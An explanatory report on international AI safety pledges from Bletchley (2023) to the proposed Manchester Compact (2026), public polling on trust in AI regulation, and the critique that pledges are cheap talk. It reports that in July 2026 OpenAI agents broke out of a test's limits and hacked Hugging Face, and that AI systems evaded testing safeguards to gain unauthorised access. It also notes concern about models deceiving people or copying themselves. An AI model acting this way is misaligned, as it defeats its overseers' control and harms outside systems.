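# Are government AI safety pledges empty, and do they pay for idle policy work?

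## What governments have promised on AI safety since 2023

Government AI safety pledges are public promises by states, sometimes joined by companies, to study and limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The current series began in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, governments and companies issued three more texts and the UK proposed a fourth. None of these documents is legally binding, and most concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

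Over the same three years, several governments also set up public bodies that test frontier models and research their risks. Skeptics object to both the pledges and the public bodies. They say that the pledges are symbolic, with leaders signing them and doing nothing more, and that the money pays officials and policy staff who achieve nothing. These claims are separate, and one can be right while the other is wrong. An empty declaration costs very little, and a good testing laboratory does not need a declaration to justify it. Judging the claims requires reading the documents closely, because the word "pledge" covers quite different things.

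### Declarations, commitments, laws and institutes

A declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty, though a government that ignores one may suffer some embarrassment. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, usually made to a government, that no law enforces. A binding law has an enforcer and, normally, penalties. The best-known example in this field is the European Union's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024. A publicly funded institute is an organisation with staff, computers and a budget. It is not itself a promise, although a promise may have helped to create it.

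The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists three results from the two-day Bletchley summit: governments signed a declaration, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and the UK launched an AI Safety Institute. On legislation, British ministers said only that they planned to publish a policy paper by the end of the year.

The table lists the main texts in order. A government whose name is missing may have refused to sign, stayed away, not been invited, or wanted more time. The clear refusals were by the UK and the US at Paris in February 2025.

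| Text | Date | Signatories | Notable names missing | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 | None of the leading AI powers | Joint study of frontier risks; national policies to match |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | 21–22 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China | Cooperation between safety institutes; work on thresholds for severe risk |
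| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first, more by February 2025 | Not a text for states | Published safety frameworks; no release of models with unmanageable severe risks |
| Paris summit statement | 10–11 February 2025 | About 60 countries, with China, plus the EU and the African Union | US and UK, which declined | Access, openness, jobs, energy use; a short passage on safety |
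| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, with the US, UK and China | None of the leading AI powers | Access to AI, skills and growth, through voluntary schemes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and the European Commission | US, China, UK, France | Mandatory testing before release; incident reporting; a possible international institution |
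| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | President Trump and AI executives | All other governments | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | US, China, Germany; Google, Meta, xAI | Common evaluation framework; shutdown mechanisms; information sharing |
| Manchester Compact | 30 November 2026 | None yet: a British proposal | Not yet open to judgement | Human intervention, disclosure, independent checks, safeguards against misuse |

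### Bletchley and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, was unusual because China signed it. The signatories agreed that frontier models carry "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they recognised that harm could come from people misusing a model on purpose or from a model not doing what its makers intend.

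The governments made modest commitments. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in each country, which could differ with national circumstances. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, and resolved to support an international research network. They did not specify any laws or funding, and the only date they gave was 2024, when they hoped to meet again.

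A smaller group went further on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU, and AI companies including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral. China was not among them. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the governments committed, "depending on their circumstances", to develop their own capacity to evaluate models. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, and those at the summit also promised to work with the new British institute on pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release. The companies' testing promises were part of this separate agreement and do not appear in the Bletchley declaration.

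The governments at Bletchley also backed a report on the state of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It became the International AI Safety Report, which several of the later texts refer to.

The Seoul summit, six months later, was more technical. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains three texts, none of which China signed. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the declaration and a statement of intent on safety science, which included an ambition to link their safety institutes in a network. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement.

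The ministers' statement is the more specific of the two about danger. The ministers described a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such a risk would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France.

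Sixteen companies made their own promises in Seoul by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced. These promises are the most detailed in the series. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called the spread of signatories, from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe, a world first. The Chinese signatory, Zhipu, accepted the company text at a summit where China's government signed neither of the state texts. More firms had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

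The central promise was to publish a safety framework explaining how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents, lays out the steps. A company first assesses a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explains how it chose them. It describes the measures that will keep risks below those thresholds and the procedure it will follow if a model reaches one. If no measure is enough, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

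The signatories also set themselves a deadline, the French summit of February 2025, which is rare among these documents. They reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided that they published their reasons. They could also withhold details if publication would raise risks or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. These terms matter in later arguments about whether companies kept the commitments. By the end of 2025, at least twelve developers had published frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislators had begun to use them as a point of reference.

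### Paris and New Delhi

The focus shifted away from safety at the Paris summit in February 2025, which France named the AI Action Summit. Most of the summit's statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, covers digital divides, open and inclusive AI, market concentration, work, and AI's energy use. Nine countries announced a platform for AI projects in the public interest. Safety comes in the fifth of six numbered points, where the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", and pledged to keep working on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information. They did not take up the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

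China, India and dozens of other countries signed. The UK and the US did not, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. Their motives seem to have pointed in opposite directions. A British government spokesperson, whom the Law Gazette quotes, complained of too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little attention to national security. Washington offered no formal reason, but Vice President JD Vance used a speech at the summit to warn that too much regulation could kill the industry. So one of the two governments that refused did so, at least by its own account, because the text was too weak. (Counts of the signatories vary slightly. The Law Gazette gives 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union, while Indian press reports speak of 61 nations.)

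New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in the series in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The hosts moved the emphasis further from frontier risk. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the change as a broader focus that includes economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability.

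The New Delhi Declaration has by far the longest list of signatories. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the first official count, 88 countries and international organisations. The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 entries: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The signatories include the US, the UK, China, Russia and Iran.

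Nearly 90 governments signed the New Delhi declaration, but its wording is very light. It has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing resources, and under most of them the signatories "take note of" a voluntary scheme, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a shared library of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy systems. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a few pages. The words "frontier" and "safety" never appear, although the signatories favour "industry-led voluntary measures" in a passage on secure and trustworthy AI. It is therefore a misreading to cite the declaration as proof that these governments have made promises about frontier AI, or as a broken safety promise.

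### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, raised the incident in a letter to the UK's AI minister on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

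Frontier risk became a diplomatic priority again that month. On 21 September, the presidents or prime ministers of most of the participating countries, with a few foreign ministers, issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the participants. The US, China, the UK and France were not on the list that day, though it stayed open for further endorsements.

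The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory pre-deployment testing and enough access for qualified outside evaluators. They called on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, help to verify compliance, and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Such an institution goes well beyond anything in the Bletchley or Seoul texts, but the leaders asked states only to explore it. They were calling on others to act rather than promising to act themselves, and they did not say which of them would legislate to make testing mandatory.

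Eight days later President Donald Trump and a group of AI executives signed a very different document after a lunch at the White House. The signatories, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report, included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The accord is one page long. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, it has four parts:

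- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but under the definitions above it is a voluntary commitment, even with a president's signature. The signatories said, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to monitor the arrangement and a person to oversee it, whom he had not yet named. Rugaber and colleagues report that the US and China had agreed the week before, during President Xi Jinping's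 visit to Washington, to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though Trump made clear he did not want to cooperate too closely with China.

The next text also came from Paris, and governments and companies signed it on 9 November. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Early press counts of the signatories differ. The Dutch version lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Five of the nine governments had also backed the September call. France and the UK had not, while Germany had backed that call but did not sign this one. The most notable absences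 among companies are Google, Meta and xAI, whose leaders had all signed in Washington six weeks before.

Both states and companies signed the Paris Call, so it is part declaration and part voluntary commitment, and some passages apply to only one group. All the parties committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a shared public repository. Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". Policy makers committed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

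The promises vary in strength. The shutdown promise is fairly plain. The promise to support outside evaluators applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which gives companies a good deal of discretion. The parties recognised the value of stronger arrangements for incident reports and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no date for any of this.

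The latest item, the Manchester Compact, is only a proposal. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek it. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists four guardrails: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and reporting of incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. No other government has yet agreed to it. Britain's AI institute will draft standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

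### The public institutes

That body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK launched at the Bletchley summit as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models and researches their risks. At first it relied on the companies' promise at Bletchley for access to unreleased models, rather than on a legal power to demand them. The government renamed it in February 2025. In a letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, explained that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of government. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office. Kyle allowed that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so loss of control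 remained part of the institute's work.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Like AISI, it evaluates models and works with developers by agreement.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. This gives it legal authority, while the British and American institutes have mainly relied on cooperation. The complaint that public AI bodies have no power may be true of AISI or CAISI without applying to the AI Office.

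Governments have also linked several of these bodies in an international network, which grew out of the statement of intent that leaders signed in Seoul. In the text published by the Australian government, the leaders suggested that cooperation might include sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, and exchanging tests or building them together. The network was first named after the safety institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories of the Paris Call want it to help make test methods and results easier to compare between countries.

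## How far the public trusts governments on AI

Opinion polls show widespread doubt about how governments handle AI, but very few ask about the pledges and institutes themselves. Most ask whether people trust the government to regulate AI, and people can answer no for at least three reasons. They may think the government is not competent to do it, or that it could regulate AI but does not mean what it says, perhaps because it listens more to technology companies than to voters. They may also oppose regulation itself, whoever is in charge. People who think ministers are insincere will probably agree with critics who call the pledges symbolic, but those who oppose regulation may be content with a pledge that changes nothing.

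The surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that doubts about governments' competence and sincerity on AI are both common, but opposition to regulation is rare. Many people distrust their government on AI and still want it to do more.

### Doubts about competence

The widest survey comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, which questioned 28,333 adults in 24 other countries between January and April 2025 and 3,605 Americans in March (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Pew asked how much people trusted their own country, the EU, the US and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Across the 25 countries, a median of 55% had some or a lot of trust in their own country, and 32% had little or none. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In the UK, 57% trusted their country and 30% did not. Opinion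 was almost evenly split in France (47% trusted their country, 45% did not) and the US (44% did, 47% did not).

More people also trusted the EU to regulate AI (a median of 53%) than trusted the US (37%) or China (27%). The EU's binding AI Act may not be the main reason, since Poushter and colleagues found that trust on AI mostly follows people's general opinion of each power. In Germany, for example, 43% of people who liked the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those who disliked it. Similarly, in most places, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their own country on AI.

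Americans express more distrust when the question names their government. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 62% of 5,410 US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively in August 2024. By February 2026 the share was 67% of 5,119 adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). A much lower share, 47%, expressed distrust in March 2025, probably because Pew asked then about "the United States" as a country. Quoting any of these figures as the level of American distrust would be misleading without the question's wording.

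Pew's question is mainly about competence because it uses the word "effectively", and so is a question that Fox News asked American voters. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 36% of voters were confident in January 2026 that the federal government could properly regulate AI, compared with 39% in 2023. The difference could be sampling error, but confidence was low in both years.

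Many respondents to Pew's surveys seem to have been judging who was in office as well as whether the government had the skill to handle AI. Between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government on AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share among Democrats rose from 54% to 74%.

### Doubts about sincerity

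Pollsters ask less often whether governments are sincere. The clearest evidence comes from a late 2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI and argues for stronger regulation. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) reports that 84% were concerned that ministers would put technology companies' needs before the public's when regulating AI. Parker, who works at the institute, points out that the Labour government had by then been in office for about eighteen months without proposing the binding rules for frontier AI developers that its manifesto had promised.

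This figure is high, and the question's wording probably raised it. People tend to say yes when asked whether something bad concerns them, and being concerned that ministers may favour an industry is weaker than believing that they do. The figure is still consistent with Pew's finding that 57% of Britons trust their country to regulate AI effectively, because a person may think the British state is able to control AI companies but worry that it will choose not to.

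In May 2026, CBS News and the polling company YouGov asked 2,064 US adults whether government policy would "make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways". According to CBS News (2026), 47% answered "probably will not" and 20% "certainly will not". Because the question was about results, the 67% must include both people who doubt the government's competence and expect it to try and fail, and people who doubt its sincerity and expect it not to try.

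### Opposition to regulation

Few people reject AI regulation itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 US adult citizens in February and March 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said too little.

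People give similar answers when the question mentions a drawback of regulation. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a US survey by the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological competition. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. They chose the rules by 80% to 9%, although 79% also thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. The pollsters did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Swartz, reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation, even though the question suggested that strict rules might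 make the US lose its lead over China.

The opposition looks somewhat larger when pollsters ask about the future. In 2024, Pew asked whether people worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About six in ten said not far enough and 16% were unsure (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*), so at most about a quarter worried more about excessive rules.

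British opinion is similar. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents told the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in November 2024 that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022. Parker reports that 82% supported mandatory safety testing in the Ada Lovelace Institute's later poll. Only 38% agreed that the UK should keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules.

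In the American surveys that break down results by party, Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean towards a party as its supporters, while CBS and Gallup report independents separately.

| View | Survey | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, 2024 | 62% | 54% | 70% |
| The same | Pew Research Center, 2026 | 67% | 74% | 61% |
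| Government policy will not make sure AI is used appropriately | CBS News, 2026 | 67% | 80% | 47% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly | Vigers and Lall | 80% | 88% | 79% |

Democrats and Republicans swapped places on confidence in government within two years. But majorities of both parties think the government has done too little, and large majorities would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety rules.

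### Distrusting the government and wanting more from it

None of these surveys reports how many people both distrust the government on AI and want stricter rules, but simple arithmetic gives a minimum. If 67% of a population hold one view and 65% hold another, at least 32% must hold both, because the two groups add up to 132%.

In early 2026, Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. Annenberg, whose fieldwork began on the same day, found that 65% thought the government had done too little. At least about a third of Americans therefore held both views, and the share would be about 44% if the two views were unrelated. These estimates are rough because the two organisations questioned different people. Pew's 2024 survey avoids that problem because the same respondents answered both questions. In that survey, 62% lacked confidence in the government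 and about 60% feared that it would not go far enough, so at least a fifth held both views.

The minimum overlap is much higher in Britain. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector first and 89% said it was important to regulate AI independently, so at least 73% gave both answers. Distrust of ministers may well be one reason these people want a regulator that ministers do not control.

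People may distrust their government on AI because they think it has done too little, so low trust does not show that the public wants governments to stop working on AI safety. The polls fit much better with the complaint that voluntary pledges are too weak than with the view that this work is unnecessary, but they cannot show whether the pledges have been empty.

### Trust in AI companies

Voluntary commitments depend on companies keeping their word, and people do not have much confidence in companies either. In both 2024 and 2026, Pew found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers in 2024, but by 2026 the share with little or no confidence was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. A 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that trust in businesses to use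 AI responsibly had declined.

People seem to doubt companies' motives more than their ability. In the CBS News poll, 78% of Americans thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to give themselves more power, although 71% also thought the companies wanted scientific and medical advances. In the UK, 51% told the Ada Lovelace Institute they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

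Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the US in 2024. About as many had little or no confidence in the government (53%) as in companies (55%). Experts at universities were more likely than those in private business to have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (60% compared with 39%).

Vigers and Lall report that 72% of Americans thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% chose the government and 37% chose the company itself. Respondents could evidently pick more than one. Government testing is the job of CAISI in the US and AISI in Britain.

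### What pollsters have asked about pledges, institutes and spending

Governments' AI safety pledges mostly concern severe risks from frontier AI, but most people think of something else when a pollster mentions AI. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that in the week of the Bletchley summit, 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while half thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. So a poor rating for the government on "AI" may reflect worries about employment or privacy that the Bletchley signatories barely addressed.

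Few polls include direct questions about the summits. Just before Bletchley, the polling company Savanta found that a majority of the British public thought it important for the UK to host the event, according to PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit*. More than half also believed that large technology firms had too much influence over AI policy. But people can value a summit without believing the promises made there. Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition* is a little more relevant, as it reports public doubts about international cooperation on AI and a wish for the UK to lead it. Gallup's US survey also has a question about working with allies, but it concerns the development of AI technology. None of the surveys from 2025 and 2026 includes a question about whether people believe governments will keep their international AI safety pledges.

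One survey does ask about a public institute. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports on an online poll of 2,010 Australian adults that a campaign for AI regulation commissioned in January 2026. Only 9% had heard of either the new Australian AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan. After reading a short, favourable description of the institute's purpose, 57% expected it to be very or somewhat effective, 24% expected it to be ineffective and 18% were unsure. The description mentioned keeping people safe and supporting regulators, but not the institute's budget, staff or record. Respondents therefore had no results to judge, but the 57% figure is still some evidence against assuming that the public regards such bodies as useless.

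Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that American voters are deeply skeptical of large federal AI contracts. This is the nearest question on spending, but contracts are separate from salaries for people who test models or write policy, and a voter could easily object to one and support the other.

None of these surveys included a question on whether governments employ too many AI policy staff, whether those staff do useful work, or whether an AI safety institute is worth its cost. They therefore don't measure how many people hold the "idle policy work" view. It may be widespread or confined to a few commentators, and the finding that 67% of Americans lack confidence in their government on AI doesn't show which.

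## The argument that the pledges are symbolic

Critics have doubted the AI declarations since the first one. After the Bletchley summit, the philosopher Carissa Véliz wrote in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that the summit would have succeeded if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement, and failed if all that remained was "a few nice photos, a toothless and vague declaration, and well wishes". Three years later, neither has happened so far. The summits have produced no binding agreement, but AISI and the International AI Safety Report both date from Bletchley.

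In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, an analysis for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2024) warned of a "governance spectacle" in which symbolic gestures obscure the need for enforceable rules.

Critics argue that because governments draft the pledges by consensus, they leave out anything that would force a signatory to change course, and that qualifiers make much of what remains optional. They also say that nobody checks whether signatories comply, that those that don't comply face no consequences, and that the countries with the leading AI developers often don't sign the stronger pledges. If all this is true, a signature is weak evidence of what a government will do.

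### Drafting by consensus

*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the Bletchley Declaration "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes about AI". It identified only one commitment, a resolve to work together towards safe and trustworthy AI, and objected that even on this the governments mostly pointed to existing initiatives.

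When 28 governments must all agree, the least willing one limits what the text can require. Consensus also tends to add goals, because governments can easily accept another one if none of them has to act on it. John Tasioulas, one of the other Oxford academics, noticed that the signatories had stretched "safety" to include "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the UN's development goals.

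The Paris summit of February 2025 is a better example because its organisers had aimed higher. *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, by the European think tank CFG, quotes the French envoy, Anne Bouverot, as wanting to "move to concrete actions" instead of collecting more voluntary commitments. CFG suggested starting with shared risk thresholds, which ministers had discussed in Seoul. The summit did not follow this suggestion. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described the leaked draft as "a vague, fluffy document bereft of firm commitments and concrete actions".

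Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a Times report that the US had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement left out existential risk, but the US still refused to sign it. The French hosts may not have needed much persuading to omit the topic, since delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss such risks as science fiction.

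The columnist Parmy Olson counted 799 words in the final statement and concluded that it "does almost nothing to help make the technology safer". But Olson credits the Bletchley and Seoul summits with winning specific promises from large AI companies to let safety institutes test their systems. The Lowy Institute also thought the separate testing agreement at Bletchley could have more substance than the declaration, if the companies really cooperated. Their criticism applies mainly to the joint statements by governments, and much less to the testing promises that companies made alongside them.

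### The qualifiers in the Paris Call

The French Center for AI Safety, or CeSIA, is a Paris non-profit that advises institutions on preventing major AI risks. In September 2025, CeSIA (2025) publicised a global call for an international agreement on red lines, things no AI system should be allowed to do. It was unimpressed by the French government's record, and wrote in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, a newsletter on French public opinion, that the February 2025 summit brought no significant progress on coordinating the response to AI risks.

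CeSIA said the Paris Call of November 2026 "lacks teeth", according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories set no shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which every developer would have to stop. Two companies could therefore get the same alarming test result and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking the agreement.

The full text, as the Government of the Netherlands published it, also has many qualifiers. The table lists the main promises and what each signatory can still decide for itself.

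| Subject | Key wording | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by outsiders | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", then "as appropriate" again | Which models outsiders examine, and how much access they get |
| Safety standards | "strict compliance" with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" | What happens in a country whose authorities have set no standards |
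| Publishing test findings | "non-sensitive findings", which "could encompass" stress-test results | Who decides what is sensitive, and what developers must include |
| Shutting models down | Mechanisms such as "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" | Whether a restriction is enough, and who tests the mechanism |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Policy makers "recognize the need" for clear legal frameworks | Whether any of them will legislate |
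| Sharing incident reports | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | Whether there will be a mechanism at all |
| Whistleblowers | Policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" | When the channels will open |

The promise on outside evaluation is probably the weakest that developers made. It requires them only to follow existing arrangements, so a company that changes nothing could reasonably claim to have kept it. The promise of "strict compliance" has much tougher wording, but its force depends entirely on national standards that may not exist. The whistleblower promise is the firmest, because it specifies who must act and what they must provide.

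There are good reasons for some of these qualifiers. Nobody should publish test results that would help someone build a biological weapon, and a small model does not need the same scrutiny as the most capable one. Binding laws contain similar words. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, requires "appropriate" security measures. Regulators and courts decide what is appropriate under a law, whereas each signatory of the Paris Call decides for itself.

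### Missing checks and missing countries

None of the governments' declarations assigns anyone to report whether the signatories have kept their promises. The Paris Call provides for national authorities and independent evaluators to oversee developers' compliance with safety standards. But nobody has to report whether governments opened whistleblower channels or companies disclosed known risks, and there is no penalty for failing to do so. Csernatoni fears that companies will therefore "pick and choose which guidelines to follow".

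A treaty would not automatically solve this problem. Csernatoni points out that the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is legally binding but lacks strong arrangements for reporting and enforcement. For Paris, Olson suggested a deadline for binding international laws and capability thresholds that trigger further audits, which is closer to what the critics want. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI regulation, told Olson that governments should also have required companies to test new systems before release and share the results.

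Any such rules would matter most in the US and China, where most of the leading developers are. Both countries signed the undemanding declarations from Bletchley and New Delhi, but neither signed the September 2026 call or the Paris Call. Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the Paris meeting in November, and that President Emmanuel Macron wrote afterwards that everyone had made commitments.

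The pattern has exceptions. The US signed the fairly specific ministerial statement in Seoul, and American companies can make promises that their government won't, as several did in Paris. Their signatures only partly close the gap, because other leading developers did not sign.

### What a signature reveals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has the same direct effect on the speaker whether or not it is sincere. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, which does not in itself make the sender any worse off. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. How much the receiver can learn depends on how closely their interests match.

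In Crawford and Sobel's best-known example, the sender sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, while the sender wants an action that is higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the sender cannot credibly report the exact number, because the receiver knows the sender has a reason to exaggerate. The sender can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the amount is 0.25 or more, no message is credible and the receiver should ignore them all.

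Governments' interests in AI safety partly match. None of them wants a catastrophe, but each may prefer that the others bear the burden of being careful. The theory would then predict vague texts, even from sincere governments. They can credibly agree that frontier AI is dangerous, but it is harder for them to say credibly how far each will restrain its own companies.

A signature is especially uninformative if almost every government would sign. If 40% of governments are sincere, and 95% of the sincere ones and 90% of the insincere ones would sign a declaration, then learning that a government has signed raises the probability that it is sincere from 40% to only about 41%. If signing meant passing an expensive law, and 95% of the sincere governments but only 10% of the insincere ones would still do it, a signature would raise the probability to about 86%. This invented example illustrates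 why critics ask for costly signals, which an insincere government would find too expensive to imitate.

In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to license AI systems before development and before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. A government that did any of these would anger powerful companies and might lose investment. Those risks don't make the policies good, but they would make adopting one much better evidence of sincerity than signing a pledge.

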